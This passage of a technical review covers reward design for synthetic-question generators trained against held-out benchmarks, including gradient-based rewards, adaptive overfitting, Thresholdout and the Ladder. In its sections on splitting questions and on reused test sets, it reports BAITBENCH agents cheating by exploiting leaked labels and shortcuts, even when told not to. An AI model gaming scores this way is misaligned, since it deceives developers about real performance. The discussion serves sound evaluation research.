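At each step, the program computes the reference gradient from the 32 solutions at the solver's current parameters. It then pairs each eligible task with an answer it has checked by running code and computes the gradient for that pair over all the solver's parameters. The reward is the cosine between this gradient and the reference gradient. Since the solver keeps changing, a type of task that gets a high reward early may get a lower one later.

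The solver learns by reinforcement from its own attempts, but the derivation of the reward assumes that it takes a step towards a given correct answer, as in supervised training. The reward therefore estimates the effect of a different update from the one the solver receives.

One ablation tested gradients closer to those used in the real training. It used REINFORCE, which estimates the gradient of the solver's success rate from sampled attempts, for both the generated tasks and the reference problems. This version took 161 GPU-hours for 200 steps, compared with 93 for the supervised version with the same random seed. At 93 GPU-hours, the supervised version was more accurate in both coding and mathematics. With REINFORCE on the reference side only, mathematics accuracy fell below 30% within the first 30 steps and never caught up.

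Much of the supervised version's advantage may come from needing less compute. Over the last quarter of training, the version with REINFORCE on both sides averaged 58.3% in coding, almost the same as the supervised version's 58.4%. In mathematics it was about two points behind, which is within the variation between runs. The reference problems also differed. The REINFORCE versions used a pool of 128 and refreshed the estimate only every 25 steps.

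The second ablation compared the cosine with the inner product, in one run each. The inner product was ahead in mathematics until about step 160, but its accuracy peaked in the middle of the run and then declined. Over the last quarter, the cosine led by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in mathematics. A late decline would be expected if the generator had learned to lengthen gradients, but a single pair of runs can't establish the cause. Both runs also used REINFORCE gradients, so they don't directly test the choice between cosine and inner product in the main version, which is supervised.

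Compared with a difficulty reward, the gradients are a moderate expense. A training step took 222 seconds instead of 163, and almost all of the extra time went into computing the reward. At equal cost the two rewards were nearly tied for most of the run:

| GPU-hours used | Lead of the gradient reward in coding (points) | Lead in mathematics (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.1 | −2.1 |
| 40 | −1.8 | −0.5 |
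| 60 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 69 | +1.0 | +0.7 |

The difficulty-rewarded runs ended soon afterwards. The gradient-rewarded runs kept improving, but they used about a third more compute for the same 200 steps, so it is unknown how the difficulty reward would have done with the same amount of compute.

### Benchmarks without written solutions

A supervised reference gradient requires written solutions, which many benchmarks lack. A coding benchmark may provide only tests of whether a solution works. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Socratic-SWE* how to obtain a reference gradient from such tests. They trained a model to write and solve repair tasks in real software repositories, and held out validation tasks from the BeyondSWE benchmark.

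The solver attempts each validation task $K$ times. If attempt $k$ produces the output $y_k$ and scores better or worse than the others by an advantage $A_k$, the task's gradient is

$$g=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_k)$ is the probability that the solver produces output $y_k$. A step along $g$ makes the better attempts more likely. The program averages these gradients over the validation tasks, computes the gradient for each generated task in the same way, and rewards the generator with the cosine between that task's gradient and the validation average. The generator gets no reward for a task unless the task first passes four checks, including whether its tests give stable results and whether at least one valid repair exists.

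This approach works poorly on very hard benchmarks. When every attempt at a problem gets the same score, the advantages and the gradient are all zero, so problems like SOAR's, which the solver had failed 128 times, would yield almost no signal. Xiao and colleagues reduce this problem by giving a repair partial credit for each failing test it fixes and each passing test it doesn't break.

Over three rounds, the 9-billion-parameter solver improved from 42.6% to 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. A competing self-play method reached 47.0%. The gradient-based system also summarised the solver's past failures and used the summaries to guide new tasks, so its lead doesn't measure the effect of the gradient reward alone.

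### From a single step to the real optimizer

The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's gradient. A step on a question therefore does not follow that question's gradient.

The difference can reverse the ranking of two questions. Suppose typical gradient sizes are 10 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, and the reference gradient is $(1,1)$. Question C has the gradient $(5,0)$ and question D has $(0,0.1)$. Their inner products with the reference gradient are 5 and 0.1, so C ranks higher. If we ignore momentum, Adam's updates are proportional to $(0.5,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The inner products are then 0.5 and 1, so D ranks higher.

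One way around the problem is to take the training step and measure the result. *Montessori-Instruct* (Li, Yu and Xiong, 2025) scores each synthetic example by its local data influence, which is how much training the solver on that example changes the loss on a reference set. It then pairs helpful examples with unhelpful ones and trains the generator on the pairs using Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The solver stays fixed during the generator's training and is updated between rounds.

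Li and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator. After two rounds, an 8-billion-parameter solver trained on its examples beat a solver trained on data from Self-Instruct, a standard method without this feedback, in 57% to 60% of comparisons, depending on how they calculated the win rate. A 1.1-billion-parameter solver won about 55%. Gains on other measures were less consistent, and on some of them the second round did worse than the first.

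*OptimSyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the gradient estimate but corrects it for Adam. It first trains the solver briefly on a tenth of the initial synthetic data to obtain Adam's running averages. A generated question's score is then the cosine between the reference gradient and the update Adam would make, weighted by the learning rate and summed over saved checkpoints.

Fan and colleagues train an 8-billion-parameter model to write a rubric, a list of requirements for a good question and answer, for each source document. A fixed 235-billion-parameter model then writes a question and an answer from the document and the rubric. This allows the use of a very large generator without training it, but the reward reaches the trained model only indirectly, since the same rubric can lead to a good or a bad question. They name this as a source of unstable training. Processing about 20,000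 samples took roughly 10 hours on eight H200 GPUs.

To check the score, they drew random subsets of 2,000 and 4,000 synthetic examples and trained a solver on each. Subsets with higher scores generally led to higher accuracy, and a fitted curve explained 57% and 54% of the variation. The score therefore helps predict how useful a large group of questions will be, but much of the outcome depends on other factors. Similarity in meaning was a poor guide, since synthetic questions close to the validation questions in an embedding space, where texts with related content lie near each other, often failed to help.

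Fan and colleagues also compared influence with three signals that rate the text itself without gradients. They used each signal to guide the rubrics and the choice of samples for a medical solver. The averages below are simple means of the reported scores.

| Feedback signal | Average of six medical benchmarks | Average without MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.3% | 44.1% |
| Similarity to educational web text (FineWeb-Edu) | 47.8% | 46.0% |
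| A language model's quality ratings (QuRating) | 48.5% | 47.1% |
| Combined ratings of professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness (PRRC) | 50.1% | 49.7% |
| Influence on the validation loss | 53.4% | 52.3% |

The last column matters because Fan and colleagues computed the reference gradient on the test questions of MedQA, a medical exam, and also reported results on MedQA. Leaving out MedQA reduces the lead over the best rating from 3.3 points to 2.7, so most of the advantage appears on benchmarks that were not used to compute the gradient. PRRC was still slightly better on HealthBench, and QuRating on Humanity's Last Exam.

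In a separate comparison that used the same large generator for both methods, *OptimSyn* averaged 50.2%. A reimplementation of *Montessori-Instruct* averaged 45% after one round, no better than the starting model, and 48.3% after two. Fan and colleagues built both *OptimSyn* and the reimplementation, and Li and colleagues designed *Montessori-Instruct* to train the generator itself, so this is only modest evidence for the Adam correction in particular.

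### Differentiating through several steps

All these scores are computed for a single step from fixed parameters, but in practice the solver trains for many steps, and what it learns from one question depends on the others. If a batch contains forty near-copies of a useful question, a one-step score rates every copy highly, even though the solver has little left to learn after the first few.

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, take the whole course of training into account with a method called Dataset Policy Gradient. They attach a weight $w_i$ to each generated example, which multiplies that example's loss during training. All weights equal 1, so training proceeds as usual. Afterwards the program calculates how much a final metric $\Phi$, such as the negative loss on a benchmark, would have changed if example $i$ had counted slightly more:

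$$r_i=\left.\frac{\partial\,\Phi(\theta_T(w))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}$$

where $\theta_T(w)$ are the solver's parameters after $T$ steps with those weights. This derivative is the example's reward. One backward pass through the recorded training run gives the rewards of all examples together.

With plain gradient descent, the chain rule spells out what the derivative contains. Suppose example $i$ enters at step $t$ and $\Phi$ is the negative reward-set loss. Then

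$$r_i=\eta\; g_{\text{ref}}(\theta_T)^{\top}\,(I-\eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{t+1})\;g_i(\theta_t)$$

where $H_s$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at step $s$. The example first pushes the parameters along its own gradient. Each later step then enlarges, shrinks or turns that push, and the reference gradient at the end measures what is left of it. If $T=1$, the matrices disappear and only the inner product remains, with the reference gradient taken just after the step. In the example of forty copies, the final reference gradient would no longer point strongly towards the skill they share, so each copy would earn less.

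*Generative Teaching Networks* extended the same kind of derivative to the generator's parameters. That works for images, whose pixels can change by tiny amounts. Text consists of separate words, so Thrush and colleagues compute the derivative only as far as the example weights and use the results as rewards for reinforcement learning.

**What the theorem assumes.** The ideal update would follow the gradient of $F$, the expected final metric of a solver trained on the generator's data. Estimating it directly gives one reward per dataset, as in SOAR. Thrush and colleagues prove that the update from per-example rewards comes close to it, with an error of order

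$$\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2}+\sqrt{\eta T}$$

for a solver that takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$ with $B$ examples each. The error comes from noise. A small change in the generator makes some examples more likely, and the method imitates this by giving them more weight in the existing dataset. Reweighting produces the same average training step as a new dataset would, but a different amount of random variation. Larger batches shrink only the first term, so the guarantee also needs small steps and not too many of them.

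The theorem assumes that the solver trains with plain stochastic gradient descent and that its training loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. It also requires bounds on how sharply the loss, the final metric and the generator's probabilities can change, and some noise in every direction of the solver's parameters. Language models don't have convex losses, and the experiments mostly used Adam and a different generator update from the one in the proof. The theorem therefore makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works for a real solver.

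**The choice of Adam mattered.** To see how finely the rewards could steer a generator, Thrush and colleagues chose targets unrelated to any skill. In one test, a small Llama model paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2, an older language model, trained on the paraphrases. The goal was to change 42 of GPT-2's weights so that the signs of the changes formed a picture of the number 67. They computed the rewards through 1, 8 or 96 training steps, with either Adam or plain gradient descent, and always tested the finished generator with 96 steps.

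Only Adam with 96 steps produced a perfect picture, and it needed a second run with different articles to do so. Generators that learned from plain gradient descent failed even after the researchers tuned the learning rate. In another test, which aimed to shrink a large weight matrix, again only Adam made reasonable progress, and with one step it soon levelled off. More steps generally helped, but the relation was weak.

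Adam made a difference even with a single step, where plain gradient descent reduces to the inner product. This suggests that an inner product can be a poor guide to the effect of a real training step. It can still be useful, though. In a language test, data from a generator trained with plain gradient descent cut a solver's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts a text, from 204 to 54 on Spanish passages; with Adam, the perplexity fell to 31. Raising mathematics performance in general probably also requires less precision than setting 42 particular weights. That may be why the uncorrected cosine in *CompassPlay* was useful, though its ablations did not test an Adam-corrected one.

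This method takes a lot of compute. A similar experiment, which embedded a scannable QR code in GPT-2's weights, used 98,304 paraphrases for each of 200 generator updates, or almost 20 million in total. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as the solver, the researchers could differentiate through only one step.

### How much benchmark information each reward carries

| Method | One reward for | Main computation | Reference solutions | What the reward depends on |
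|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR | 64 questions | 16 training runs per step | Final answers only | Number of correct answers |
| *CompassPlay* | Each question | One gradient per question and one reference gradient per step | Written solutions | Cosine with the gradient of those solutions |
| Xiao and colleagues | Each task | Several attempts per generated and validation task | None, but needs tests | Cosine with a gradient from the solver's own attempts |
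| Li and colleagues | Each example, then pairs | A training trial and a loss measurement per example | Reference answers | Which of two examples helped more |
| Fan and colleagues | Each question and answer | One gradient per question, after a short training run | Reference answers | Cosine with Adam's update, rescaled within a batch |
| Thrush and colleagues | Each example | Differentiation through 1 to 96 training steps | Reference text, if the target is a benchmark loss | Example's effect on the final metric |

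A detailed reward helps the generator learn faster, but it also lets the generator learn more about the reward set. In SOAR, the four copies for one set of questions give 256 answers in total, so the number of correct answers has 257 possible values and carries at most about 8 bits of information. Over 800 rewards, that is roughly 800 bytes. A run of *CompassPlay* can score up to 192 tasks at each of 200 steps, for a total of up to 38,400 separate scores.

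Scoring questions separately can also preserve information that a shared score loses. Suppose the reference gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$ and two questions have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their separate scores, 0.6 and 0.8, completely determine the reference gradient. A single score for practising on both questions would be proportional to the sum, 1.4, which would be the same if the reference gradient were $(0.8,0.6)$.

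Accuracy depends only on whether the final answers are right, while a supervised reference gradient depends on every word of the written solutions, including their notation, layout and order of steps. A practice question can therefore score higher because its solution is laid out like the reference solutions, even if it doesn't improve the solver's accuracy. When the reference gradient comes from the solver's own attempts, as in the work of Xiao and colleagues, there are no supplied solutions whose wording could affect it, though it still reflects the topics and the tests.

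These figures are upper limits, and a generator could learn far less. A real solver has billions of parameters instead of two, so a few hundred scores per step constrain only a small part of the reference gradient. The generator also doesn't see the gradients behind its scores, so it can't solve for the reference direction as in the example. It only becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. Averaging over many reference problems dilutes the peculiarities of each one, and a method that keeps only the better of two examples gives the generator a single bit per pair.

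Still, the limit matters in practice. Thrush and colleagues trained a generator with per-example rewards, and it learned to write an arbitrary 32-character identifier that never appeared in its prompts, while a generator rewarded with one score per dataset learned none of it. Their target was the loss on that one string, so every reward favored the same few characters. With a benchmark of several hundred questions, a generator would most easily learn from such rewards what the questions share, such as a common answer format.

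## Choosing, sizing and reusing the reward set

To limit how much a generator learns about a reward set, a developer can include more questions, use each one less often, or return less detailed scores. The developer should make these decisions before training, while every question is still unused.

### Dividing the questions before training

The preparation has five steps:

1. Describe the skill in a sentence that doesn't mention a benchmark, such as "solving linear equations stated in words". The sentence later helps decide which other benchmarks are a fair test of transfer.
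2. Choose one or more reward benchmarks that require the skill, have answers a program can check, and leave the solver room to improve. Rule out contaminated benchmarks as far as possible, and set aside a transfer benchmark at the same time.
3. Split each reward benchmark into a reward set, a selection set and a test set.
4. Write down who or what may see each set, and how often. For example, the training program may score the solver on the reward set at every step and on the selection set every 20 steps, and nobody scores it on the test set until the end.
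5. Log every evaluation with its date, checkpoint, question set, purpose and score. Include abandoned runs, since a developer who tried ten settings and reports one has still chosen the best of ten.

A random split can fail when questions are related. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents prediction tasks in which some shortcuts raised a public score but failed on hidden data. In one task, rows from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up a source's typical value instead of predicting it from the features. The lookup stopped working on hidden rows from new sources. Randomly splitting a maths benchmark with ten variants of each problem creates a similar weakness, so all ten variants of a problem should go into the same set.

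If an AI agent runs the experiments, the developer should enforce the split with file permissions rather than rely on instructions alone. When Prasad and colleagues added a rule against cheating to the agents' instructions, the share of runs judged to be cheating fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, provide a good example of giving each dataset a fixed role. Their system, Forge, improves the prompts of a language-model program and writes new training examples based on the program's failures. Forge uses the validation set to decide which prompts to build on, when to write new examples and which prompt to keep, but none of the validation questions enter the training data or serve as a source for new examples. Yuan and Qian use test scores only for reporting. They also had GPT-5.5 compare every generated example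 with the validation and test questions, and checked a random 10% by hand. Neither check found a generated example with the same meaning as a validation or test question.

That audit makes copying unlikely, but the validation scores still guide the search. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, the final prompt raised the validation score by 32 points, from 60.2% to 92.5%, and the test score by 18 points, from 66.6% to 84.7%. Of the 14-point difference between these gains, about six points come from the original prompt scoring lower on validation than on test, and about eight from the final prompt scoring higher. Forge picked the final prompt from at least 26 candidates using only 57 validation tasks, which could explain some of the eight points, though the two sets also contain different tasks. Forge's validation set serves as both a reward set and a selection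 set, which a system with a held-out reward should keep separate.

Developers also need measurements that nothing in the system optimises. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write practice problems related to one difficult programming problem, using a reward based on their difficulty. They also logged the variety of the practice problems, their similarity to the target problem and the randomness of both models' outputs, but did not use these measurements as rewards, filters or criteria for choosing a checkpoint. Each run lasted 50 steps, and they did not pick the checkpoint that did best on the hidden tests.

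The same rule suits a held-out reward. If similarity to the target problem had been part of the reward, the generator could have raised its score by copying phrases from that problem, and similarity would no longer have been a useful warning sign.

### How chance inflates the best score

A solver's score on a set of questions differs from its accuracy on all questions of that kind, because the set may happen to suit it. For a solver with true accuracy $p$ and $n$ independently drawn questions, the standard error is

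$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, this is 6.25 percentage points for 64 questions, the number SOAR uses for each score, and 1.6 points for 1,000 questions.

The error grows when a developer picks the highest of many scores. Suppose 100 solvers all have a true accuracy of 50%, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest of the 100 errors is on average 2.51 standard errors above zero. With 64 questions, the standard error is 6.25 points, so the top-scoring solver appears on average 15.7 points better than it is. The table shows this inflation for other numbers of questions and solvers.

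| Questions | Standard error (points) | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.25 | 9.6 | 15.7 | 20.3 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

Inflation grows slowly as candidates are added, but halving it takes four times as many questions. Keeping it below one point with 100 candidates would take about 15,700 questions, more than most benchmarks contain.

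In practice some candidates really are better. Suppose the true accuracies of the 100 solvers vary with a standard deviation of two points. With 64 questions, the top scorer will score about 16.5 points above the average solver, but its true accuracy will be only 1.5 points higher. With 1,000 questions, its measured lead will be 6.4 points and its true lead 3.9. Using a small set exaggerates the top scorer's lead and tends to result in choosing a worse solver.

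Repeated attempts don't replace additional questions. Yuan and Qian's test set for AIME, a mathematics competition, has 90 entries, made up of 30 problems attempted three times each. At 50% accuracy, the standard error would be 5.3 points for 90 independent problems and 9.1 points for 30. The test set's actual standard error is somewhere between these, and would reach 9.1 points only if the solver always got the same result on all three attempts at a problem.

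### Shared questions and fixed pools

The errors in the example were independent, but candidates in a real system usually answer the same questions. If the set happens to contain many easy problems, every candidate's score goes up, and this doesn't help any of them win because winning depends only on the differences between their scores.

If the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For example, if two checkpoints are each 50% accurate and exactly one of them is right on 8 of 64 questions, the correlation is 0.75, and the inflation for the best of 100 falls from 15.7 points to 7.8. Copies of one solver after a few training steps are often at least this similar. Comparisons between them are therefore more reliable than the standard error of a single score suggests, but each score is no more accurate.

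Many systems draw a new random sample of questions for each step. This prevents the generator from fitting one sample, but the samples still come from the same pool. SOAR's MATH reward set has about 360 problems, so over 200 steps with 64 problems each, every problem comes up about 36 times. The sampling noise averages out, and the generator learns to raise accuracy on those 360 problems, partly by fitting whatever distinguishes them from the rest of the benchmark. *CompassPlay* instead uses the same 32 reference problems at every step.

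A larger sample makes each reward less noisy, and a larger pool reduces how much the generator can gain by fitting the pool's peculiarities. When evaluation takes a lot of compute, a developer can draw small samples from a large pool.

### When each score shapes the next generator

The usual statistical corrections assume that the candidates were fixed before anyone saw a score. If $k$ fixed solvers answer $n$ questions, the probability that any score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

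$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 100 solvers and 1,000 questions, all the scores are within 6.4 points of the true accuracies with 95% probability.

A held-out reward breaks this assumption because each score changes the generator, which affects the next solver. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues call this adaptive analysis in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Once a solver depends on earlier scores from the same questions, those questions are no longer an independent sample for evaluating it, and an ordinary confidence interval can be too narrow.

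Suppose a program that knows nothing about a benchmark of 1,000 yes-or-no questions submits 100 sheets of random answers and sees each score. It reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote on each question. After the reversals, the sheets score 51.3% on average, but combining these weak hints gives the vote a score of about 60%. The same procedure would do no better than a coin flip on new questions, so the benchmark score is about 10 points too high. The bound for fixed solvers allowed for an error of only 6.4 points, and the best single sheet would have reached only about 54%.

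A generator's updates are more like this vote than like picking the single best sheet. Each update uses a noisy score to make some kinds of question slightly more probable, and these small changes add up over hundreds of updates. But the generator can change the solver's answers only through practice questions, so fitting is probably slower and less precise than in the example.

### The reusable holdout

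Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that allows many adaptive evaluations on one holdout set. It requires a second set that the developer may use freely. In the system described here, the reward set could be the free set and the selection set the protected one. The algorithm starts with a threshold $T$ and a budget $B$, and handles each new solver as follows:

1. Calculate the solver's accuracy on both sets.
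2. If the two accuracies differ by less than $T$, with some random noise added to the threshold, return the accuracy on the free set.
3. Otherwise, return the accuracy on the protected set plus random noise, and reduce the budget by one.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Suppose the threshold is four points. If a solver scores 52% on the reward set and 50% on the selection set, the developer will usually be shown 52% and learn only that the two scores are close. If a later solver scores 60% on the reward set and 51% on the selection set, the developer will be shown a score near 51%, which reveals overfitting to the reward set and uses up one unit of the budget. The noise keeps any single protected question from having much influence on the reported score, so later solvers cannot easily adapt to particular questions.

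The guarantee covers any way of producing the solvers, including a trained generator, as long as it learns about the protected set only through these answers. For $m$ evaluations, an allowed error of $\tau$ and a failure probability of $\beta$, the required number of protected questions grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}.$$

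In the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, the number of evaluations appears only inside logarithms, so a reward set can support many evaluations if few of them reveal overfitting. But the constants are very large. For 800 evaluations, an error of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten evaluations that reveal overfitting, the theorem requires about 68 million questions. The proof covers the worst case, and Dwork and colleagues note that tighter constants are possible. Still, a benchmark with a few hundred questions is far too small for the formal guarantee.

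Thresholdout also fits poorly inside a reward loop. While the reward-set and selection-set scores agree, the generator receives its ordinary reward-set score, so the algorithm has no effect on training. Once the generator begins to fit the reward set, nearly every evaluation uses some of the budget, and the algorithm soon stops returning scores. It makes more sense to run Thresholdout occasionally as an alarm, with the budget limiting how many alarms a developer can act on before replacing the selection set.

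### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine-learning competitions in which participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin $\eta$, and rounds it to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise, the algorithm repeats the previous best.

With a margin of two points, five successive checkpoints might produce these results:

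| Checkpoint | Actual score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 40% |
| 3 | 43.5% | 44% |
| 4 | 42.0% | 44% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 46% |

The developer cannot tell whether the second checkpoint was slightly better than the first or just luckier. This is intentional, because an adaptive search would otherwise exploit small random differences. The published score can change at most about $1/\eta$ times, so even a very long series of submissions reveals little.

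Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the published best score differs from the true best accuracy by at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

with high probability, for $k$ submissions and $n$ questions. Under the rules of Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, the worst-case error grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead. The guarantee is weaker than Thresholdout's in one respect, because it covers only the best score so far and not every solver's accuracy. It also says little about small sets. With 1,000 questions and 800 submissions, their theorem allows an error of roughly 40 points at 95% confidence. The practical case for the Ladder rests more on their experiments, in which a deliberate attack quickly distorted Kaggle's leaderboard but caused only a small error in the Ladder's.

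If the Ladder supplied the generator's reward, it would return the same number for most sets of questions, so the generator would learn nothing from most steps. A developer could instead use the Ladder on the selection set to decide whether a new checkpoint should replace the current best. SOAR's promotion rule also requires a minimum improvement, but it doesn't provide the same protection because the generator still receives every score on the reward problems.

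Overfitting to the selection set also accumulates across separate runs. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. By the same reasoning, a developer who compares four training runs on one selection set, and lets the results of one influence the others, needs about four times as many questions for the same guarantee. The limit on evaluations should therefore apply to all runs in the project combined.

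### Evidence from heavily reused test sets

People have reused test sets for years with less damage than these worst cases allow. Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality and found little overfitting even on Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard, where the errors were generally within the range expected from chance.

Larger studies found similar results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but models that did better on the old test sets generally also did better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared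 public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little substantial overfitting.

Some reasons for this resilience may also apply to question generators. Competing models tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the inflation from picking the best of many scores, and copies of one solver make mistakes that are at least as similar. Two other reasons probably don't apply: people choose models partly on grounds unrelated to the leaderboard, such as experience with other datasets, and Kaggle limits how often they can submit. When a generator is trained only on a held-out reward, nothing else determines which questions it learns to produce, and it may receive thousands of rewards in one run. The studies of human competitions didn't test that kind of search.

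Prasad and colleagues' experiments come closer, because their AI agents repeatedly edited a program to raise a public score. In one task, the correct labels were coin flips, so no honest method could reliably exceed 50% accuracy. In runs that AI judges labelled as cheating, public accuracy was a median of 25 points higher than hidden accuracy, while the median gap in the other runs was half a point. But the agents could open the file with the public labels, which a generator normally cannot do, and the judges saw the hidden scores before deciding. The results show that an automated search can produce a large false gain when it has access to the labels, but not how much a generator would gain from scores alone.

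The human evidence therefore makes severe fitting less likely than the theory alone suggests, but it is a weak basis for trusting a reward-set score. A developer can measure fitting directly by comparing the gain on the reward set with the gain on the test set. Suppose each set has 400 questions, accuracy rises by 5 points, and the solver's result changes in either direction on 20% of the questions. Each gain then has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 3.1 points. A gap below about six points could easily be chance, so the developer might find no significant gap even if the whole 5-point gain were specific to the reward set.

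### Comparing the safeguards

**A larger reward pool** is the most dependable way to keep the generator from overfitting to individual questions, and it requires no change to the algorithm. However, questions from one benchmark share the same format and topics, so the generator can still overfit to those.

Rotating the reward questions can reveal overfitting if the developer never reuses them after their block ends. With 1,000 questions, a developer could use ten blocks of 100 for 20 steps each. The first score on each new block then comes from questions that have not yet influenced the generator. If accuracy regularly drops when the block changes, the generator was probably fitting the old blocks. Each score has a standard error of about five points, so the developer should average over all the changes rather than rely on a single drop. Random draws from a fixed pool don't allow this check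 after the first few steps.

**Using several reward benchmarks** reduces how much reward the generator can gain by fitting the format of any one of them, but averaging the gains can hide this problem. If one benchmark improves by six points and the other two don't improve, the average rises by two points, just as it would if all three improved by two. Rewarding the smallest of the three gains would distinguish these cases, but it makes the reward noisier and ignores real progress on the other two. A reasonable compromise is to reward the average and use the separate gains on the selection sets to choose a checkpoint.

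**Coarser rewards** reduce how much the generator can learn about the questions. Dwork and colleagues give a simple argument for this. If all the feedback from a set fits into $b$ bits, it can lead to at most $2^b$ different final solvers. Applying the bound for fixed solvers to all of them gives a failure probability of at most

$$2^{\,b+1}e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

A SOAR run with 800 rewards of 8 bits each would need about 222,000 questions to guarantee an error below ten points with 95% confidence. With one bit per reward, the number falls to about 28,000, which is still far too many for most benchmarks. A generator that learns only whether a generated set was better or worse will also usually need more training steps, and the additional rewards cancel part of that reduction.

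By the same calculation, checkpoint selection needs far fewer questions, about 530 for ten yes-or-no answers. A developer could ask, for example, whether each new checkpoint beats the last accepted one by three points. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also recommends returning only yes or no, for confirming hypotheses that researchers developed on other data.

**Early stopping on a separate selection set** takes little compute and can detect overfitting to individual reward questions. The developer keeps a checkpoint from before selection accuracy began to fall. But frequent checks bring back the best-of-many problem. With 200 questions and 50 equally good checkpoints whose scores have a correlation of 0.75, the highest-scoring checkpoint looks about 4.0 points better than it is. With ten checkpoints, the gap is 2.7 points.

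Good stopping points can also be hard to find. Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-Network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, studied a network that weights existing training examples to lower a validation loss. Under the usual objective, the network first learned to distinguish useful examples from harmful ones, then pushed most weights towards zero and lost much of that ability. They note that early stopping can preserve some of it, but only after considerable trial and error. Each trial uses the selection set again. When they changed the objective so that the network predicted a separate value for each example, the decline disappeared. Their network selects examples rather than writing them, so a generator may behave differently.

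For the 1,000-question algebra benchmark, a sensible default is to draw the reward samples from all 400 reward questions, check the selection set no more than ten times with a fixed margin, and leave the 400 test questions untouched. If the budget allows more questions, they are most useful in the reward pool, where they make it harder for the generator to fit the reward questions, and in the test set, where they make such fitting easier to detect.

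## How a generator learns the benchmark's own patterns

Even with a large reward pool, a generator can fit the format, topics and difficulty that one benchmark's questions share. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) warn developers that synthetic data optimised for a benchmark can fit its "specific quirks". A benchmark is an incomplete sample of its field, they argue, and it often contains wrong labels and may cover some topics far more than others. They don't test this experimentally, but they recommend evaluating on varied, recent datasets.

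### Four things a generator can fit

Suppose the reward benchmark is the algebra benchmark from earlier, with 400 questions in the reward set and 400 in the test set.

In the narrowest kind of fitting, the generator rewords individual reward questions. One reward question might ask how many litres of a 50% acid solution a chemist must add to 3 litres of a 20% solution to get a 30% solution. The generator might then write: "A painter has 3 litres of paint containing 20% blue pigment. How many litres of paint containing 50% blue pigment must she add to get 30%?" The numbers and the answer, 1.5 litres, are the same. A solver that practises on such questions improves on the reward set but hardly at all on the test set.

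Developers can also look for this kind of fitting in the generated questions. If they split the benchmark at random into equal reward and test sets, about half of the generated questions should have their closest match in each set. A share well above half in the reward set suggests that the generator has learned particular items from it. The share can also differ from half by chance, because many generated questions resemble each other. Repeating the count for the untrained generator provides a baseline.

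A generator can also learn the benchmark's answer format. Some competitions accept only whole-number answers, so a question about the equation $6x=4$ might end with "The solution is $m/n$ in lowest terms. Find $m+n$." The correct answer is 5, and a solver that answers 2/3 gets no credit even though it solved the equation. Practice on questions with this ending raises the solver's accuracy on both the reward set and the test set. The gain disappears when the developer rewrites the test questions to ask for $x$ itself.

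Mistakes and conventions in the answer key have a similar effect. If the key gives only the positive solution of $x^2=9$, practice that teaches the solver to drop the negative solution will raise its benchmark score but make it worse at algebra.

Fitting the topic mix is harder to recognise because the solver does learn something. Suppose 40% of the benchmark questions involve quadratic equations, and the generator writes mostly questions such as "Find both solutions of $x^2-5x+6=0$." If topic $t$ makes up a share $w_t$ of a benchmark and accuracy on it rises by $\Delta_t$, the total gain is

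$$\Delta=\sum_t w_t\,\Delta_t .$$

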